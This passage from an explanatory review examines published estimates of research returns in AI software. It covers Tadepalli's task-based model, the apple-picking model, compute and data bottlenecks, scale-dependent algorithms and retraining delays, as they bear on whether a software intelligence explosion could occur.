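The ratio equals r only if growth has been steady for some time. When companies start hiring faster, software takes a while to respond, and a ratio measured during that delay is too low. The two growth rates should also cover the same years, but Tadepalli acknowledges that his do not. He measures staff mostly since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, whereas some of his efficiency data go back to 2012. If research effort grew more slowly before ChatGPT, this mismatch also makes r look too low.

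Finally, the estimates assume that people did nearly all the research. If AI did a growing, uncounted share, effort rose faster than staff numbers did, and the estimated ratio is too high. The assumption was reasonable for most of the period the data cover, but it becomes less accurate as AI does more of the work, so data from 2026 and later won't necessarily produce better estimates.

### The published estimates

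*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods for estimating returns to research. Its result for computer chess is the lowest central estimate in the table below. Tadepalli compares this result with his own, Eth and Davidson's, and two others from 2025, one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
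|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, judged from several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI software, mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

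Most of the central estimates are above one, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above one. The estimates also share data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. For example, Tadepalli's estimate and Eth and Davidson's both use a finding that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system halves about every nine months.

Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 depends a good deal on judgement. They start from estimates of r for several fields: 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. They then argue that r should be up to twice as high because improvements made after training multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps twice as high again because AI also acquires new abilities, which efficiency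 measures don't capture. Both doublings are guesses. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed, since software progress may have depended on growing computing power.

They also derive an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, because the median type of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. They rightly advise readers to be very cautious about this estimate, since most programmers don't invent algorithms. Nearly half of the types of algorithm hardly improved.

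These figures imply that returns to research diminish much faster in AI software than in chips. On Tadepalli's central estimate, an r of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the effort needed for steady growth by 1.9, compared with 1.15 for transistors on a chip and 8.6 for the whole American economy. If no research is duplicated, the corresponding β is 0.93, about the same as the lowest value that Bloom and colleagues found among listed companies, so returns diminish more slowly in software than in most research. Even Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 implies a β of 0.53, more than twice the value for chips.

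### How fast software improves

Tadepalli combines four measurements of efficiency growth. The last column of the table shows the value of r calculated from each measurement alone, using his growth rate of 0.86 for research effort.

| What became more efficient | Period | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
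| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition systems to a fixed performance | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that appear at any scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The first measurement is the most relevant, because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from prices, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But their estimate covers few models over a short period, and its 90 per cent interval runs from a 1.5-fold to a 6.8-fold improvement a year. Before such corrections, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score.

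The second and last rows measure different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Gundlach's group retrained old designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year, not far from the 2.7-fold in the second row. However, changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training accounted for about 2,700-fold of the gain, which leaves only 2.6-fold over the whole period for everything else. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which gains would continue if computing power stopped growing.

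Older measurements vary just as much. Eth and Davidson list work in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 to 6 months for translation, every 4 months for the game of Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models they settle on six months, a compromise between about eight months for training, which leaves out improvements made after training, and less than four months for the cost of running a model, which partly reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. A six-month doubling time would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 1.6.

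### Counting the research effort

The measures of research effort in the ratio are no more reliable. The estimate of 1.4 for image recognition uses the number of researchers in the field, which ignores changes in how able or well equipped they are. Other estimates count published papers, but companies keep much of their research secret and many engineers who train models publish nothing. Counting a company's total staff includes lawyers and salespeople. Tadepalli mentions several alternatives to his figure, and the table shows how each would change r if efficiency grew at 0.92 a year.

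| What counts as research effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 1.08 |
| Staff of AI laboratories | 2.4-fold | 1.05 |
| OpenAI's staff and experimental compute together | 3.2-fold | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 4.4 |

The second and last rows differ because they attribute the improvements to different groups of researchers. If the leading laboratories produce nearly all the improvements that matter, their own rapid hiring is the right measure of growth in research effort. If they depend heavily on ideas from elsewhere, total effort has grown more slowly than their staff, and r is higher.

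Language-model research does borrow from other fields. In 2024, participants in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible cut the training time by 8 per cent using a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer-vision design. A count of language-model researchers would not include the work on that design. But adding all computer-vision researchers would overstate the effort that went into language models, because most computer-vision papers never help a language model.

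Erdil and colleagues warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that measures of inputs and outputs are often scarce, poor in quality and strongly correlated. When research effort and efficiency have both grown smoothly for a decade, many explanations fit the data equally well, including that a third factor, such as cheaper computing, drove both.

A larger data set would not solve all of this. Research effort grew at most two- or threefold a year during the period covered by the data, whereas automated research could multiply it by a thousand in a short time. Applying r to that case assumes that the formula holds far outside the tested range.

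### Why many weak researchers do not replace a strong one

Tadepalli's main objection to earlier work is that the standard model treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI would do better research than a strong one.

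His alternative divides AI research into many tasks, all necessary. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computation. People do the rest. The number of people and the amount of inference compute stay fixed, so only better software can increase research.

The tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in Tadepalli's baseline. His formula then gives the figures below for total research, where 1 is the amount the human researchers could do without AI. The size of the AI workforce is the number of human researchers it equals on the tasks it can do.

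| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 10 times the human one | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

Across the first row, AI becomes vastly more efficient but still does only half the tasks. Amdahl's law applies again here, and research rises less than sixfold because it has to wait for people to do the other half. Down the first column, AI comes to do nearly all the tasks, but its workforce stays the same size. Research stops at 11 times the human level because human and AI workers together amount to no more than that, and automating more tasks only divides the same computation among more of them.

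An explosion therefore requires both to improve, and Tadepalli defines a separate return for each. The efficiency return is the number of times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, which is the r of earlier studies applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling in the last column doubles for each doubling of research. Both returns must exceed one for an explosion, and the lower one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down in the long run.

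Humans always do some of the tasks in this model, and an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks they do shrinks fast enough. This makes the condition easier to test on present data, but Tadepalli accepts that it makes the model unsuitable for studying a world in which AI does all the research.

The model also reintroduces part of the assumption it was meant to remove. Within a single task, Tadepalli treats brilliant work as equivalent to adequate work done with fewer resources. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The objection about Radford and the students still applies if great researchers stand out for exceptional work on a few tasks rather than for being able to do more tasks.

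### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

There is no public list of the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's *time horizon*, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that the hours people spend on tasks follow a *Pareto tail*, declining in a regular way as the tasks get longer. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, which he estimates at about 60 per cent. If people still did half of the work, they would do 20 per cent of it after one doubling and 8 per cent after two.

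From 2023 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would not happen in a software intelligence explosion. On these figures, each doubling of research effort cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5. Because of how the tasks combine, this raises the ceiling on research about 11-fold. The capability return is the number of doublings in that rise, 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

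The 60 per cent figure is the weakest part of this chain. Tadepalli fits it to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, out of 96 with measured times, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If he included every task above one hour, each doubling would automate only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the capability return would fall to about 1.4. Unlike a real research project lasting months, the tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. People may spend much of their time on work that an AI can't do, even when the work is short.

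No one has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI and human researchers either. Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of the whole economy. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the capability return would again be about 1.4. Combining that assumption with the lower estimate from shorter tasks gives a return of about 0.5, which would be low enough to prevent an explosion.

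### What 49 per cent means

To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli gave each of six inputs a range of possible values and drew 200,000 random combinations.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would change it. He says it is not the probability of an explosion. He gives half the weight to the estimate of efficiency growth based on prices and a sixth to each of the other three, but there are no data for choosing between these weights and others. Equal weights would lower the central efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.92, and the share of draws in which it exceeds one from 56 per cent to about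 42 per cent. Leaving out the very low estimate would raise the central value to 1.26 and the share to about 70 per cent.

The simulation also assumes that its model is correct. The model omits experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and no draw allows for AI automating everything or for past relationships no longer holding. We should expect a result near one half when the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and the error around it is large.

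His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle holds up better. Efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

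Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to slow AI could concentrate on efficiency. Under his baseline, cutting the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion. But the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so regulators could not know whether such a cut was unnecessary or far too small.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, depart further from the standard model. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. If *q* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and *h* and *a* are the amounts of searching by humans and agents, then:

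share of apples left = q e^(−h−a) + (1 − q) e^(−h)

Only the term for the low apples includes the agent's searching. The table shows what the agent and a person would each pick alone if the agent can reach 60 per cent of the apples and finds them five times as fast as a person for the same money.

| Spending | Picked by people alone | Picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 38% |
| 1 | 63% | 60% |
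| 3 | 95% | 60% |

The agent starts well ahead of people and then stops making progress. A sensible laboratory would spend about 0.36 units on the agent, the point at which another dollar would find just as much if spent on people, and then switch back to people. Progress would jump when a new agent arrived and then continue at the human rate from that higher level. Running the agent twice would not produce twice as much. Cunningham and Shetty put the work of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another. In either case, more runs would not add up to a second week or month.

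Cunningham and Shetty's best evidence comes from a contest to train a small language model quickly. Since May 2024, participants have reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 successive records. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty describe two AI contributions in detail. One replaced slow code with standard faster code, which saved about 1.2 per cent, and the other merged two operations, which saved about 0.9 per cent.

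In another experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small model for about two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together shortened training by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said the gains were real but the work was not novel research.

These examples fit the model, but people also make easy improvements. Many human records in the contest used known techniques, and one gained 8 per cent from upgrading a software library. The evidence also ends in April 2026 and covers agents that stronger ones have since replaced. The model predicts that each new generation of agents will find harder improvements, so it doesn't imply that agents will keep making only small ones.

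The model's most important implication for the estimates of r is that efficiency gains may add less to research than they seem to. Most of those estimates assume that halving the cost of running AI doubles the research it does. But the extra copies add almost nothing if they can make only discoveries that earlier copies have already made. Tadepalli's model leads to the same conclusion when capability does not improve, though he criticises Cunningham and Shetty for treating AI labour as abundant and so leaving out efficiency.

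Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which the agent grows taller as it picks. Progress then sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the agent's present reach. For example, if every centimetre of extra height gives access to apples that add another 0.8 centimetres, an initial gain of one centimetre leads to total growth of five centimetres, where it stops. If the figure is 1.2, growth continues. Which case applies depends on how many simple improvements remain undiscovered at each height. Past human research provides little evidence about that, because people picked from the whole tree at once.

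The model leaves out some things that might help agents. For example, a discovery such as the Muon optimizer creates opportunities for many small adjustments that an agent can then make. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this, and it is one reason they expect overall progress to look smoother than the model suggests.

### How far software is from its limits

Whatever r is today, it must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can't become infinitely useful. How far software is from that limit affects how long any acceleration could last. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that software could still improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings.

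Their calculation compares AI training with human learning. Learning over a human lifetime takes roughly 10^24 calculations in the brain. Extrapolating from earlier models, they expected training OpenAI's GPT-6 to take about 10^29. If each calculation is equally useful, the brain learns 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) more efficiently. They add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution had to build brains under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

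The comparison at least supports the view that human-level AI would not be close to the limit. Eth and Davidson similarly say that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible. But the number is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and the largest part of the total is based on opinion. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author said they had estimated the limits by asking various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain. The co-author agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the paper's simulations, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

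A distant limit may do little to prolong acceleration if r starts near one. Suppose that r fell by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reached zero after 43 doublings. Starting from 2, it would stay above one for about 21 doublings, by which time software would be roughly three million times as efficient. Starting from Tadepalli's 1.07, it would drop below one after fewer than three doublings, so acceleration would end after about a sevenfold improvement, with nearly all of the possible ten-trillion-fold improvement still to come. The straight-line decline is only an assumption, and r could instead stay level for a long time before falling. Still, the early behaviour of r matters more to the size of an explosion than whether the limit is 9 or 17 orders of magnitude away.

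Software can also improve a great deal even as progress slows. In an example from Eth and Davidson, automated research initially doubles software every month, but r is 0.7, so each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, which they think may be comparable to a year of present progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

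## The physical inputs of AI research

Most estimates of r also assume that AI researchers never run short of anything else they need. But AI research needs computers, and in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed. Many people nonetheless think that AI research escapes the limits on physical innovation.

### Chips, electricity and data

AI companies use chips for research in three ways. *Experimental compute* tests ideas, often on models much smaller than the ones a company sells. *Training compute* produces the final version of a model. *Inference compute* runs trained models, including AI systems that do research. If the number of chips is fixed, using more of them to run AI researchers leaves fewer for those researchers' experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, the share of its research compute used to run coding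 systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been 1% or less at the start.

Extra inference compute can stop yielding improvements, as the apple-picking model predicts. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but almost stopped finding them once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, kept making progress for longer.

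A fixed stock of chips needs a roughly constant supply of electricity, so power is not an additional limit on a software intelligence explosion. Power and local opposition do limit how fast the stock can grow. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The stock is still growing quickly, however. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

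The last input is data, which includes text from the internet, examples written by experts and records of people at work. Computers generate some of it, but much of it has to come from people or the physical world.

### Experiments and final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

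The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research spending over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch assumed two years, which puts that spending at $2 billion, and added the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. Epoch then estimated the cost of each final training run. The largest, for GPT-4.5, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The total is approximate because the investor documents included a projection for the end of the year.

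Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of the research computing budget at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments make up a somewhat smaller share of calculations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix errors and restart failed jobs.

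If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. Heavy spending on experiments is therefore good evidence that more of them would help at present. But it doesn't show what would happen if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold without a matching increase in experiments. That depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation.

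### Can researchers replace computation?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only direct estimate of σ, inferred from how four AI companies reacted to prices. If computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company will use about three times as much computation per employee with a σ of 0.5, ten times as much with a σ of 1, and a hundred times as much with a σ of 2.

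The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, and the price of computation comes from what cloud providers charge to rent chips. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records.

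Whitfill and Wu analysed the data in two ways. The first counts computation directly and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, researchers and computation would easily replace each other, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second counts *frontier experiments*, meaning how many times the company could train its current best model with its research compute. This gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments work in fixed proportions, like pilots and single-seat planes, and extra researchers without extra experiments achieve nothing.

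The results differ so much because computation became far cheaper between 2014 and 2024, but training runs grew even faster, so the price of one frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computation. If the input is computation, they bought much more of it as its price fell, as one would expect if it can replace people. If the input is instead frontier experiments, they kept paying for them despite the rising price, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

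Whitfill and Wu also work out the conditions for an explosion at each value of σ, once AI can do everything human researchers do. The conditions below use the notation of the standard model.

| σ between researchers and computation | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | β below λ, so r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | β below λ multiplied by the weight of researchers in research effort |
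| Below 1 | β below zero |

The last condition is very demanding. If β is below zero, ideas get easier to find, and a constant number of human researchers would already have been enough for an explosion. The middle condition is also hard to meet. If researchers have a weight of one third and computation two thirds, roughly in line with an estimate that salaries make up a third of the cost of developing a model, r would have to exceed 3, far above Tadepalli's 1.07 or Ho and Whitfill's 1.89. An explosion on fixed chips therefore seems to need a σ above one, unless r is much higher than most estimates.

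Neither result is reliable enough to decide the matter. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed σ, which should not have happened if counting computation directly were correct. This is a reason to prefer the second approach, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computation each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant across companies and years. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

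The figure of a third comes from the same reports of OpenAI's spending that Epoch used, and Epoch's breakdown implies that research took about nine times as much computation as final runs. A wrong ratio would not affect σ if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. A company that moved from small experiments to large ones over the decade would have changed it.

The first result is also less stable than it appears. The table gives σ when Whitfill and Wu change the data or the method.

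| Data or method | σ, computation | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for the last column but not for the 0.89, which is below the threshold of one. The 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so its true value could also be below one.

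An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of staff and computation and compare their progress. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Researchers rarely need to test an idea at full size. If a run with a thousandth of the computation reliably predicts the result of a full one, a company can do a thousand informative experiments with the computation that one full run would use. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier on the number of frontier experiments. A fixed multiplier doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, because it raises the limit that computation places on research only once. To remove that limit, AI would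 have to keep getting better at learning from small runs, so that the multiplier rose along with the number of researchers.

Experiments might also need less computation as software improves. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a model of a given ability takes half the computation to train, so the same chips can test twice as many models of that ability. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of frontier experiments. If a company uses all its training compute for its best model, better software makes that model more capable but no smaller, and an experiment of that size still takes the same number of chips for the same number of days. Additional experiments on models at last year's level therefore help if the lessons carry over to this year's models, but not if each generation has problems that appear only at its own size.

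More thought could also go into choosing experiments. If nine out of ten experiments turn out to be useless, and AI researchers could recognise all nine in advance, the same chips would produce ten times as many useful results. This gain would also end, once every experiment was worth running, but a tenfold speed-up would still be a very large change. Nobody has measured how much computation is currently wasted on useless experiments.

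### Improvements that need large computers

Small experiments can reveal more if new methods work equally well at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small model of modern design, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most replacements increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The combined gain from the modern components was little more than a third of the product of their separate gains.

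The second set of experiments used models of several sizes, up to 29 million adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It compared the *Transformer*, a 2017 design that nearly all language models now use, with the *LSTM*, the design it replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. By contrast, improvements to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

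The other change whose benefit grows with scale is in how to divide a larger computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a larger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction and extrapolated all their results to the scale of leading models in 2023.

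| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The total is about half the 6,930-fold gain in an earlier version of the study. At a much smaller scale, comparable to that of the study's own experiments, the gain was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law implies over ten years.

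These results complicate the estimates of r. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, a company that discovered nothing after 2017 but bought larger computers every year would still appear to improve its algorithms. Its efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but would not rise when measured against an earlier Transformer.

To assess whether a software intelligence explosion could happen, we need to know how quickly new discoveries improve efficiency at a fixed scale. At the scale of 2023, everything in the table except the Transformer together improves efficiency less than tenfold. Even if all of that improvement came in the six years after the Transformer, efficiency grew by at most about 46 per cent a year. Dividing this by Tadepalli's growth rate for research effort gives an r of about 0.4.

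This is probably too pessimistic. The calculation starts just after the largest discovery of the period, so it assumes nothing like it will happen again. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out better data and the step that divides text into units for the model. Another estimate of total progress, 22,000-fold, is 6.5 times theirs, and if the whole difference arose in the same six years, r would be about 0.8. They stop at 2023, before reasoning models, which by one estimate were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. They also extrapolate from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, using an LSTM that might scale better with more careful tuning.

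Their study also offers evidence on whether small experiments can predict large ones. An idea that looks mediocre at small scale may be excellent at large scale, so a laboratory short of chips could discard its best idea. The 2020 recommendation was wrong partly because it relied on models that were too small. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with small models, by testing several sizes and following the trend. If their extrapolation is sound, AI researchers with few chips could do the same.

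### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how scale could stop an explosion. The usual assumption is that capability, *C*, equals the quality of the algorithms, *A*, multiplied by training compute, *T*. If *T* is fixed, doubling *A* always doubles *C*. They suppose instead that:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms then help only as long as *A* is below *T*.

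| Training compute (T) | Algorithms (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first two rows, doubling *A* doubles capability. In the third, making the algorithms ten times better adds nothing, because the company lacks the computing power to use them. With *T* fixed, capability never exceeds *T* squared, so an automated laboratory could keep discovering better algorithms at an accelerating rate without producing a better model.

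In the last row, the company has ten times the computing power, and capability rises a hundredfold because the company can now use the algorithms it had already discovered. A fixed stock of chips would therefore delay progress while unused discoveries accumulated, and progress could jump when new chips arrived.

Nobody claims that this formula describes real AI. Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation of the evidence that counts less against an intelligence explosion. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to own larger computers every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed number of chips. University laboratories do have a reason, but they are small. A company with a million AI researchers and no new chips would direct its research toward such algorithms. This explanation is plausible,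 but there is no evidence yet on how many of these algorithms exist.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that dependence on scale could be a reason to expect either slower or faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. Progress would be slower if the future resembles the past, because less of the past improvement would have happened without more chips. But if each level of computing power makes new kinds of algorithm worth finding, past progress is a poor guide, and a poorer one the later an intelligence explosion starts. There might be many more algorithms to discover in an explosion that began with a hundred thousand times today's training compute than in one that began now.

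### Progress in data

Analysts often call any AI improvement that extra computation doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) doubts that most of this improvement comes from better algorithms, and thinks a large part comes from better training data, meaning data closer to the tasks people want models to do.

Millidge's main example compares two openly available models, Llama 2 from Meta and Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. He describes their design and training methods as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Companies now pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build copies of websites where AI agents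 can practise. Two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion when Millidge wrote.

Millidge acknowledges that he relies on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He suggests training an old and a new design on both old and new data to see which change matters more. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the creators of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. A tenfold gain is substantial but much smaller than the one Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer. Such comparisons don't cover the specialised questions and practice environments that Millidge considers most important, which came into wide use mainly after 2023.

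If he is right, another problem with the estimates of r is that the staff numbers of AI companies don't include the experts who write training examples. If spending on these experts grew faster than staff numbers, research effort grew faster than the estimates assume, and r is lower than estimated.

Whether data could also stop an intelligence explosion depends on where the data come from. For mathematics and programming, an AI can generate problems and a computer can check the answers, so the data come from the same chips as everything else. This is partly true of AI research too, since every experiment leaves a complete record. Cunningham and colleagues think that selecting better web text gives a one-time boost, but that companies could expand and partly automate the supply of practice environments. Forethought examined data bottlenecks and was sceptical that they would stop an intelligence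 explosion from accelerating. It considered the objection that AI would need millions of recordings of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. That is a more serious obstacle to AI that can do every job than to AI that only does AI research.

### Retraining each model from scratch

Even with enough chips and data, a company can't benefit from a better training method until it has trained a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much this slows the feedback loop. Its central estimate assumes that, without retraining, software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles.

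For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The company can achieve this by using one doubling of efficiency to halve the computation used in training rather than to make the model smarter. Training then takes half the time on the same chips. The pace doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

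This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which training still takes 100 or 30 days when AI takes over all the research. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity, which stands for the real limit, whatever that is.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
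|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining delays the explosion by a factor of two to three and a half, but doesn't prevent it in any of these cases. The delay could be shorter, because Forethought's model leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better scaffolds and more efficient ways of running an AI model. Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

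But shortening runs conflicts with the evidence on scale. It requires an algorithm that is twice as efficient to stay twice as efficient when the company halves the computation. If efficiency falls as runs get smaller, halving the training time takes more than one doubling of efficiency. In the extreme example with *A* and *T* both at 100, halving *T* cuts capability from 10,000 to 2,500, and no improvement in *A* can restore it. Retraining is therefore a minor delay if algorithms work equally well at every scale, and possibly a major one if they don't.

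### AI experiments and laboratory experiments

Like laboratory biology, AI research is constrained by limited equipment and by the need to run some experiments in sequence. Both fields also rely on imperfect substitutes for the real test. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one, just as results from rats may not hold for people.

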